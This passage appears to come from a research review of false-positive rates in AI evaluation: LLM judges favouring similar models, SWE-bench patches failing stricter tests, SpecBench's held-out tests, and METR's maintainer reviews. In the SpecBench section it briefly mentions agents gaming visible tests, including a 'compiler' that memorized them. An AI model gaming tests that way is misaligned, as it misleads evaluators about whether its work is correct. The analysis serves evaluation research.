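These judges marked down models stronger than themselves and inflated the scores of weaker ones, especially those from the same company, although the above might lead one to expect the most inflation for the strongest models. This can happen even while the FPR rises. For example, suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key for a weak and a strong model.

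| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the judge is correct (passes) | 45 | 67 |
| Correct, but the judge is wrong (fails) | 5 | 18 |
| Wrong, but the judge is correct (fails) | 25 | 3 |
| Wrong, with the same wrong answer as the judge (passes) | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong, with a different wrong answer from the judge (fails) | 13 | 3 |
| True score | 50% | 85% |
| FPR | 24% | 60% |
| Graded score | 57% | 76% |
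| Score inflation | +7 points | −9 points |

The FPR rises from 24% for the weak model to 60% for the strong model for two reasons. First, the judge is itself wrong on 80% of the questions that the strong model gets wrong, compared with 50% of those that the weak model gets wrong. Second, when both the judge and the model are wrong, the strong model gives the same answer as the judge 75% of the time, compared with 48% for the weak model.

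But the strong model has only 15 wrong answers, so fewer of them pass. It also answers 18 questions correctly that the judge gets wrong, and it loses a point on each. The weak model loses only 5 points this way. In general, score inflation under this kind of judge is

P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

A perfect model has no wrong answers for the judge to pass, so its graded score would equal the judge's own accuracy. In this example, a model that answered all 100 questions correctly would score 70%, no matter how often the judge agreed with other models' mistakes.

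### Whether judges that read answers also mark down strong models

A judge that reads an answer can recognize a correct solution that it wouldn't have found itself, which should reduce the penalty for stronger models. In the example above, the share of correct answers that pass falls from 90% for the weak model to 79% for the strong one, but in Zhou and colleagues' grid that share rose slightly as the models grew more capable.

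However, Zhou and colleagues calculated acceptance rates only on problems that every model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The weakest models in the grid had 2 or 3 billion parameters, so this restriction excludes many of the hard problems that a judge is likely to get wrong. A strong model would be most at risk of losing points on those problems.

Across all the problems, Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected more correct answers on harder ones. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution for 39.1% of the correct answers it rejected on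 hard problems.

This can make a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose a judge gets a three-option question wrong and passes only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer, and if other models choose the two wrong options equally often, it passes half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on hard ordinary-language reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

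The grid can't show which effect is larger for judges that read answers. Its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers come from different subsets of problems, so combining them wouldn't give a model's score inflation. The FPRs do show how often a stronger model must be wrong for false passes to add more to its score than to a weaker model's. For example, if the FPR is 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one, and the weaker model gets half of its answers wrong, the stronger model would have to get more than 19% wrong.

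### When similarity matters more than capability

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in 14 subjects. They asked each question twice, once as multiple choice and once for a free-text answer. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its errors were to other models'. Nine judges then graded the free-text answers as correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer.

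Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much two models agreed beyond what their accuracies would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The result is 0 for models that agree only as often as unrelated models would and 1 for complete agreement. Their measure also accounts for which wrong option each model favors and how much probability it gives each option.

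Across the nine judges, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all nine remained statistically significant.

The effect could be large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, passed 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If those accuracies roughly hold for the free-text answers, the judge inflated the weaker model's score by 30 points and the stronger model's by 16.

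The same figures give a minimum FPR for each model. At most 41 of every 100 answers from Qwen2.5-7B were correct, so at least 30 of the 71 that passed were wrong, which gives an FPR of at least 51% (30 of 59). For Llama-3.1-70B the minimum is 33%. Its FPR could have been as high as 51% only if the judge also rejected more than a sixth of its correct answers. The judge therefore probably had a higher FPR for the weaker model, against the general trend, because that model came from its own family.

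Larger judges were less affected by similarity. Among the Qwen judges, the correlation between similarity and score, after controlling for accuracy, was 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger judge's scores also followed accuracy more closely. These results favor using stronger judges, but because models' errors become more alike as capability rises, a less biased judge could still be grading models whose mistakes increasingly resemble its own.

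These are correlations, and models that resemble a judge may share other traits that the judge favors. As Goel and colleagues point out, showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### How much a correct reference helps

If judges miss errors because they don't know the answer, giving them the answer should help. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, along with reference answers, and the other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered every question, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models also served as judges.

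Krumdick and colleagues measure the judges' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa combines both kinds of error, and it can change even when neither error rate does. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.70 if half of the answers are correct, but only 0.53 if 90% are. A lower kappa for a stronger model's answers therefore wouldn't prove that the FPR had risen.

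One of their tests avoids this problem by giving the judge a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and asking which is correct. Half the answers are always correct, so a change in that proportion can't affect kappa. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't.

A human-written reference removed most of this weakness, giving GPT-4o a kappa of 0.80 on the questions it couldn't answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker judge, agreed with the experts more closely with human-written references than GPT-4o did with none. An earlier version of the paper gives slightly lower figures for GPT-4o with its own answers, 0.78 and 0.14.

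The benefit came mainly from the reference being correct. Krumdick and colleagues compared different references on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, and this time had the judges grade one answer at a time.

| Reference given to the judges | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by humans | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

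The difference between the human-written references and the checked GPT-4o references is within the margin of error. Wrong references mostly made judges reject correct answers, and judges rarely passed incorrect ones. Those rejections would make a strong model's score too low, much as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Unchecked references can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4-written references for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They corrected these before running their own tests.

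With a correct reference, a judge only has to compare two answers, so it may be able to grade a model that solves the problems better than the judge can. But Krumdick and colleagues' main results combine the answers of all six evaluated models, so they show that a reference makes judges more accurate, not whether it stops the FPR from rising with capability. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' grid with references would test this directly.

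### Newer judges and models

None of these four studies includes the frontier models of 2026. The strongest models Zhou and colleagues evaluated were from the GPT-4o and Qwen3 generation, and the rise in FPR they measured may be larger or smaller for today's models.

Norman (2026) tested more recent judges: 21 models from nine providers, including frontier models available in April 2026, which made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance lowered the judges' agreement with the benchmark's labels by 33 to 41 percentage points, so raw agreement can greatly overstate how good even current judges are. But the main findings compare judges on agreement, consistency and bias, and don't show how a judge's FPR changes with the capability of the model it grades. To measure that for current systems, researchers would need to run 2026 models as both judges and evaluated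 models on the same problems, with answer keys reliable enough that the few answers marked wrong really are wrong.

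## Re-testing passed code with stricter tests

Researchers can measure how often unit tests pass wrong code by running the passing code against stricter held-out tests and counting the failures.

Write A for a model's score on the ordinary tests and B for its score once code must also pass the held-out tests. If the held-out tests judge every program correctly, and the ordinary tests never reject correct code, then B is the true success rate p, and

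- score inflation = A − B
- false share of passes = (A − B) / A
- false-positive rate (FPR) = (A − B) / (1 − B).

All three fractions have the same numerator, so a study that reports one of them often contains the data for the others. Re-testing assumes that programs that pass the held-out tests are correct and programs that fail them are wrong. But some wrong programs pass the held-out tests too, and some held-out tests reject correct programs. Nobody re-examines the code that failed the first time, some of which may have been correct.

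### Why weaker models seemed to have the higher rate

An early study of this kind appears to contradict the grids of judges and models. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its code passed. They collected at least 200 solutions per model for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. They then took the solutions that passed the original tests and re-ran them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the extended versions of those test suites.

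One problem is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B's solution also rounded every number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

On both benchmarks, weaker models had the higher "false positive rate", and it fell almost in a straight line as accuracy on the extended tests rose. However, Stroebl and colleagues use the term for the share of passed solutions that are wrong, which is the false share of passes. To get from there to the FPR, divide the share of outputs that are wrong and pass, FPR·(1 − p), by the share that are right and pass, TPR·p, and rearrange:

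FPR/TPR = [P(wrong | pass) / P(right | pass)] · p/(1 − p).

In this study the TPR is 1, because a solution counts as correct only if it passes the original tests too. The formula therefore gives the FPR itself. Suppose the false share falls from 35% for a model that solves 30% of problems to 10% for one that solves 80%. The FPR then rises from 23% to 44%. In fact, if the false share falls in a straight line and reaches zero at perfect accuracy, so that it equals b·(1 − p), the FPR is

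b·p / (1 − b + b·p),

which rises with p for any b between 0 and 1. So the finding about weaker models is compatible with a rising FPR, and taken at face value even suggests one.

It can't establish one, because the published rates are averages over tasks. A model that keeps trying until something passes ends up with one answer per task, so Stroebl and colleagues calculate the false share for each task and weight all tasks equally. The formula needs the false share among all passed attempts, which can be very different from that average.

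Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show the size of the error. They divide the problems into an easy 58%, which the model solves 87% of the time, and a hard 42%, which it solves 13% of the time. The original tests pass 25% of its wrong solutions, so 4% of passes are wrong on easy problems and 63% on hard ones. Because hard problems produce fewer passes, only 16% of all passes are wrong, but averaging the share of wrong passes across problems gives 28%. Putting 28% into the formula gives an FPR of 50%, twice the true figure. The size of this error depends on how a model's successes are spread over the problems, so it could differ between models and create or hide a trend.

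A model's average also leaves out tasks it never passed, which affects weak models most. Cohere's Command Light had no passing solution for a substantial fraction of HumanEval, even after 1,000 attempts per problem. Its passes would probably have been least reliable on those tasks, so leaving them out may make it look more reliable than it is.

The extended tests also had faults, so Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, usually because the benchmark compared large numbers incorrectly. They also removed tasks on which solutions passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Much of the remaining effect came from problems with poor original tests, where more than 10% of passes were wrong. These made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems.

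The share of passes that are wrong also limits what retrying can achieve. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passed solutions, no number of retries lets the weak model catch up. Retrying can also make results worse, because models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, and later passes come mostly from hard problems, where more of them are wrong. When the penalty for a wrong pass was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison.

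### When every model passes the visible tests

HumanEval problems need only a few lines of code. In SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, agents have to build 30 complete programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

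Zhao and colleagues define the gap for a program as

share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. This 65-point gap is similar to score inflation, except that it is based on the tests a single program passes rather than on tasks, as a leaderboard score is.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. They could run the visible tests and revise their code over many rounds, and every model ended up with a nearly perfect score on those tests. Scores on the held-out tests varied far more. The more capable models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but capability here means the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is a rough proxy for the ability to build a compiler. The gap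 was also still large among the most capable models. Claude Code's was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organized its search for a solution.

The FPR approaches 100% when agents can fix whatever the visible tests catch, so we can learn almost nothing about the FPR from the shrinking gap. If every program passes, inflation and the false share both equal 1 − p. For example, if 40% of a weak model's programs are right and 70% of a strong model's are, inflation falls from 60 points to 30, although the tests caught none of either model's mistakes. The SpecBench result is still good evidence that stronger models build better programs.

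Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate exploits, such as a "compiler" that had memorized the visible tests, were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

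A gap can also come from something the developers never thought to test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 programs to check it. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests on SpecBench and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from tests that feed the compiler invalid code and expect an error message, whereas the standard suite checks only valid programs.

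### Re-testing fixes to real software

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and asks for a patch that fixes it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened. To grade a patch, the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem, so a patch can break something else and still pass.

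*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches of three tools, ignoring tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results. The FPRs below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Tool | Original score | Passing patches that failed | False share of passes | Score inflation | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
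| CodeStory | 62.2% | 26 of 311 | 8.4% | 5.2 points | 12.1% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 23 of 301 | 7.6% | 4.6 points | 10.4% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 19 of 265 | 7.2% | 3.8 points | 7.5% |

All three rates rise with the score. With only three tools, and counts this small, that could easily be chance.

The projects' own tests also miss errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the fix in at least one case. Such differences aren't always errors. They examined 77 of these patches by hand, judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain errors, they estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the figure would be about 30%.

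### Do larger scores lose more points?

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested many more agents with new tests that GPT-5 wrote in two stages. In the first, it wrote tests that ran fix-related lines of code the existing tests never reached. In the second, it wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed all the tests so far, then wrote tests to catch them.

The top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 11,041 passing patches, of which the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%. Because the measured share of wrongly passed patches depends so heavily on who wrote the held-out tests, comparisons between studies are almost meaningless, though comparing agents within one study is safer.

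Among the top 30 agents, those with higher scores didn't lose more points. The ten highest-scoring agents lost 14.1 points on average, the next ten 14.6 and the last ten 15.0. The correlation between an agent's original score and its drop is about −0.07. But these agents' scores range only from 70.4% to 78.8%. The software that lets a model read files and run commands also makes a large difference to the drop. Gemini 3 Pro lost 12.0 points in one agent and 17.4 in another.

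A second set of results is more useful here. It covers 29 models in agents that can act only through a command line, with scores from 8% to 74%. The table shows nine of the models, and its last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Original score | Score with new tests | Drop | False share of passes | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 | 22% | 39% |
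| Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 50.6% | 17.0 | 25% | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 45.8% | 19.0 | 29% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 43.4% | 16.6 | 28% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 12.8 | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 12.0 | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.4 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.2% | 9.4% | 3.8 | 29% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 2.4 | 30% | 3% |

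Here the drop does rise with the original score over most of the range. It is largest for Claude 4 Sonnet, which scores 46% with the new tests, and slightly smaller for the strongest models. This roughly fits a steadily rising FPR, which would make inflation peak at or below a true success rate of 50%. The false share barely changes, even though the FPR rises more than tenfold.

So the same patches give three different answers, depending on the measure. A stronger model's wrong patches are much more likely to pass, but its passing patches are about as reliable as a weaker model's, or slightly more so. The number of points by which scores are inflated rises with model strength up to the middle of the range, then falls slightly.

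Part of the rise has a simple explanation. A weak agent often produces a patch that does nothing useful, which any test will catch, while a strong agent's failures are more likely to be near misses. The increase in the FPR is still real, but it doesn't require the strong agent to be especially good at hiding mistakes. The scores are also totals over all 500 tasks, so they can't be used to separate harder-to-catch mistakes from a shift toward tasks with weaker tests.

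### What if the new tests are wrong?

A false share that stays near 25% for every model is somewhat suspicious, because faulty new tests would produce the same pattern. If the original tests never passed a wrong patch and the new ones rejected a quarter of correct patches at random, every model would lose a quarter of its score, and the calculated FPR would rise steeply with capability even though the true FPR stayed at zero.

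The next table compares this case with the data, pooling the 29 models into three groups by original score. The last column shows what the FPR would be if only half of the rejected patches in each group were really wrong.

| Group | Average original score | Average drop | FPR from the data | FPR produced by faulty new tests alone | FPR if half the rejections are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 68.9% | 17.0 | 35% | 36% | 22% |
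| Middle ten | 57.6% | 15.4 | 27% | 25% | 15% |
| Bottom nine | 18.9% | 5.2 | 6% | 6% | 3% |

(The bottom group includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10.2%, which looks far too low for that model. Leaving it out changes little.)

Faulty tests alone would fit the data almost perfectly, so the scores can't rule out that explanation. Yu and colleagues' own inspection is evidence against it. They checked all 500 tasks, found 53 where the new tests demanded details specific to the developers' fix, and corrected those tests. The results above include the corrections. With the new tests for those 53 tasks left out, the remaining new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of those that had passed. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

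This makes it unlikely that most of the rejections are mistakes, but many may be debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text before using it. The original tests tried only text passwords, and the new ones tried a number. The patches are wrong only if people should expect a numeric password to work. Wang and colleagues' 51 undecided patches suggest that such cases are common.

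Even if half the rejections in every group are mistakes, as in the last column, the FPR still rises about sevenfold, which is a reason to trust the direction of the trend. The new tests may be wrong more often about strong models' patches than about weak models', since a strong model may be better at finding a valid fix that differs from the developers' own, but the difference would have to be extreme to flatten the trend.

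Harder tasks don't seem to come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer fixes in several languages, and the best agent scored 45.9% on it when Yu and colleagues collected their data. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, stricter tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The sample contains only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop is larger than it would be on the full benchmark.

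### Tests that reject correct solutions

The original tests can also be too strict. When a user removed a required column from a table in the astronomy library Astropy, the program printed a confusing error message. The developers wrote a better one and added a test that, as Yu and colleagues point out, requires its exact wording. A patch with an equally clear message in different words would fail.

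For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter out tasks with overly specific or irrelevant tests, leaving 500 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and found tests with the same fault.

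At least 82 tasks on Verified, or 16.4% of the benchmark, have these flawed tests. If the tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score at most 83.6%. A weaker model would lose fewer points, because it would fail most of these tasks anyway. For example, if a weak model wrote correct patches for 10 of the 82 tasks and a strong model for 60, the weak model's score would be 2 points too low and the strong model's 12 points too low. The measured gap between them would therefore be 10 points too small.

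The same audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the developers' fix could reproduce wording it would not have guessed, and so pass an over-strict test that a more capable model without that memory fails.

Over-strict original tests also make the FPR look too low, because correct patches that fail them are counted as caught mistakes. Of every 100 patches from the top ten command-line models, 31 failed the original tests and 17 passed but failed the new ones, so 17 of the 48 wrong patches passed, which gives the FPR of 35%. If 10 of the 31 were correct, 38 patches would be wrong and the FPR would be 45%. The correction would probably be smaller for weak models, which write fewer correct patches for the affected tasks.

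Over-strict tests in the original suite therefore tend to hide a rise in the FPR with capability, while those in the held-out suite can exaggerate it. To work out how far these effects cancel, people who know the software, such as its maintainers, would have to review individual patches, including the rejected ones.

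## Human review of work that passed an automatic grader

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of patches of this kind. Four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes.

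The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest of these models dates from September 2025. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failing patches that the maintainers reviewed as a check. In the main results, METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

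To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers weren't told who wrote each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23% of all patches, or 39% of those that passed.

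The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. Even 16 points is a lot of score inflation, at least if "correct" means "good enough to merge".

### Did the gap grow as models improved?

METR found that the adjusted gap widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and called this only weak evidence of a trend. Among the four models that were state of the art when they came out, the gap widened by an estimated 4.1 points a year, but the standard error of 12.1 is too large to tell whether it was growing or shrinking.

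This restriction removes only GPT-5, which passed the tests on 61 issues, two fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Removing GPT-5 lowers the average gap from 24.2 to 20.6 points, which implies that its own gap was about 39 points, assuming the average weights every model equally. A good part of the apparent trend may therefore come from one recent model's lower-quality code.

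The direction also differed between projects.

| Project | Average gap (standard error) | Change in gap per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points (4.1) | +21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 points (5.2) | +23.7 points (10.5) |

METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The ratio of the test-based horizon to the maintainer-based one was 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 20 for GPT-5 and about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows no clear trend. The only finding METR considers robust is that the tests overstate the horizons.

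Even if the gap did widen, passing patches may not have become less reliable, because more patches were passing. The share of issues on which a model's patch passed the tests rose from 32% to 66% in about 15 months, or roughly 27 points a year. On the adjusted figures, about 42% of passing patches were wrong. If that share had stayed constant, the gap would have widened by about 11 points a year, slightly more than it did. The share of passing patches that were wrong was therefore probably flat, as it was when Yu and colleagues re-tested patches with stricter tests.

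### What happens to the false-positive rate

The FPR can rise even if the share of passing patches that are wrong stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 passing patches out of 95, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63. If, for illustration, half of each model's passing patches were wrong, the older model would have 15 wrong patches that passed and 65 that failed, for an FPR of 19%. The newer one would have 31.5 that passed and 32 that failed, for an FPR of 50%.

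Acceptance rates differ between models, but METR puts them all at roughly one-third to one-half of passing patches before adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) likewise reports that between half and two-thirds were rejected. If the maintainers accepted half of a model's passing patches, and would have accepted only 68% of good ones, then about 26% of the passing patches were wrong. The estimated share of wrong patches therefore ranges from about 26% to two-thirds.

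| Share of passing patches that are wrong | FPR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | FPR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 11% | 34% |
| 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 67% | 24% | 57% |

The FPR rises even if the older model's rate is at the high end of its range (24%) and the newer model's is at the low end (34%). So the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact acceptance rates, but it does depend on what the maintainers count as a wrong patch.

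If half of the passing patches are wrong, the drop in failing patches alone would have raised the FPR from 19% to 32%, and the extra wrong passes alone would have raised it to 33%, so the two contribute about equally. As with the stricter tests, the drop in failing patches may mean that the newer model produces fewer hopeless patches. The totals can't show how much of the rise depends on which issues it fails.

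All of this assumes that the tests rejected only bad patches. The maintainers' check supports that assumption, finding a valid patch among the rejected ones for just 1 of 27 issues. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests on many of the benchmark's tasks.

### Broken code or poor style?

Unit tests can't check whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions. If the grader is only meant to check that the code works, a working patch that a maintainer rejects for its style isn't a false positive.

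METR asked the maintainers whether they rejected each patch mainly because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was too low in quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Patches with such errors are the clearest false positives, because the tests should have caught them.

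The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Acceptance barely improved with Claude 4 Opus, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. According to LeadDev's article, newer models mostly no longer produce functional failures.

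The FPR for functional errors alone could therefore have risen or fallen. If 10 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 30 passing patches didn't work (an invented number), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have a lower FPR only if fewer than 5 of its 63 didn't work. That is possible, given how METR describes the newer models.

The maintainers may also have missed functional errors, because they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests and they couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. METR also told them not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

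In an earlier study by METR (2025), the success rate depended heavily on whether success meant passing tests or being ready to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests that the projects' developers had written. METR staff reviewed 15 patches, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

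All 11 patches that failed the tests had functional errors, as did one of the four that passed. The other three worked, but all four passing patches needed more tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting.

| What counts as wrong | Wrong patches | Wrong patches that passed | FPR | False share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional errors only | 12 | 1 | 8% | 25% |
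| Anything that prevents merging | 15 | 4 | 27% | 100% |

There are too few patches for the percentages to mean much. But METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers needed for the whole job. Much of the work was therefore already done, and calling all four patches simply "wrong" hides that.

Comparing the two METR studies also can't show a trend, because their tasks differed in size. The human-written solutions changed more than 500 lines on average in the earlier study and about 17 in the later one. Both projects in the earlier study also had high standards for documentation and testing. The agents in both studies couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, which human developers normally do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers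 would accept.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Mathematics has a similar problem, because most benchmarks check only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check, step by step, solutions whose final answers were correct. A solution failed if it skipped essential steps or contained faulty logic, a calculation error or a misunderstood concept. The reviewers could ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer.

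In one case, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to find the ratio of two very large sums. It listed seven steps, such as "simplify the formula", carried out none of them, and answered 245. An answer checker passes this response. The problem comes from a public competition, so the model may have memorized the answer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues define the "false positive rate" as the share of correct final answers that come from flawed solutions, which is the share of passes that are false. On AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, this rate was higher for general-purpose Llama models than for Qwen models specialized in mathematics, mainly because the Llama models skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the Llama model with 70 billion.

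A bigger model's passes were thus less reliable than a much smaller one's, but size is a poor measure of capability when the smaller model has had special training. The comparison may also be skewed by how solutions were selected. Each model wrote 256 solutions per problem, and a separate scoring model picked the one to be graded. That scoring model was developed as part of training the same Qwen mathematics models, so it may have been better at picking out sound solutions from them than from Llama.

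For the largest Qwen model, the false share was also higher on harder benchmarks. This can happen without a rise in the FPR, as an invented example with 100 solutions per benchmark shows.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 90 | 30 |
| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong final answer | 10 | 70 |
| False share of passes | 10% | 40% |
| FPR | 47% | 15% |

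On the hard benchmark, a correct answer is a much weaker sign that the solution is sound, but the checker catches a far larger share of the bad solutions because most of them end in a wrong answer. If a stronger model's results on the hard benchmark resembled the model's results on the easy one, a smaller share of its correct answers would come from bad solutions (a lower false share), but the checker would pass a larger share of its bad solutions (a higher FPR).

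Even among stronger models, the share of correct answers that come with invalid proofs can vary a lot. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants and finalists from national selections check solutions to competition problems. For problems with a final answer, they judged the proofs only of solutions that got it right. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Both were among the leading models of the time, so capability is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

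### When reviewers disagree

The maintainers in METR's main study rejected almost a third of human patches that their own projects had once merged. They rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections seem to concern final details. In LeadDev's article, Simon Ritter of the software company Azul argues that what counts as bad style is often just the maintainer's opinion.

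When METR counted any passing patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Differences over final details therefore explain some of the gap, but far from all of it.

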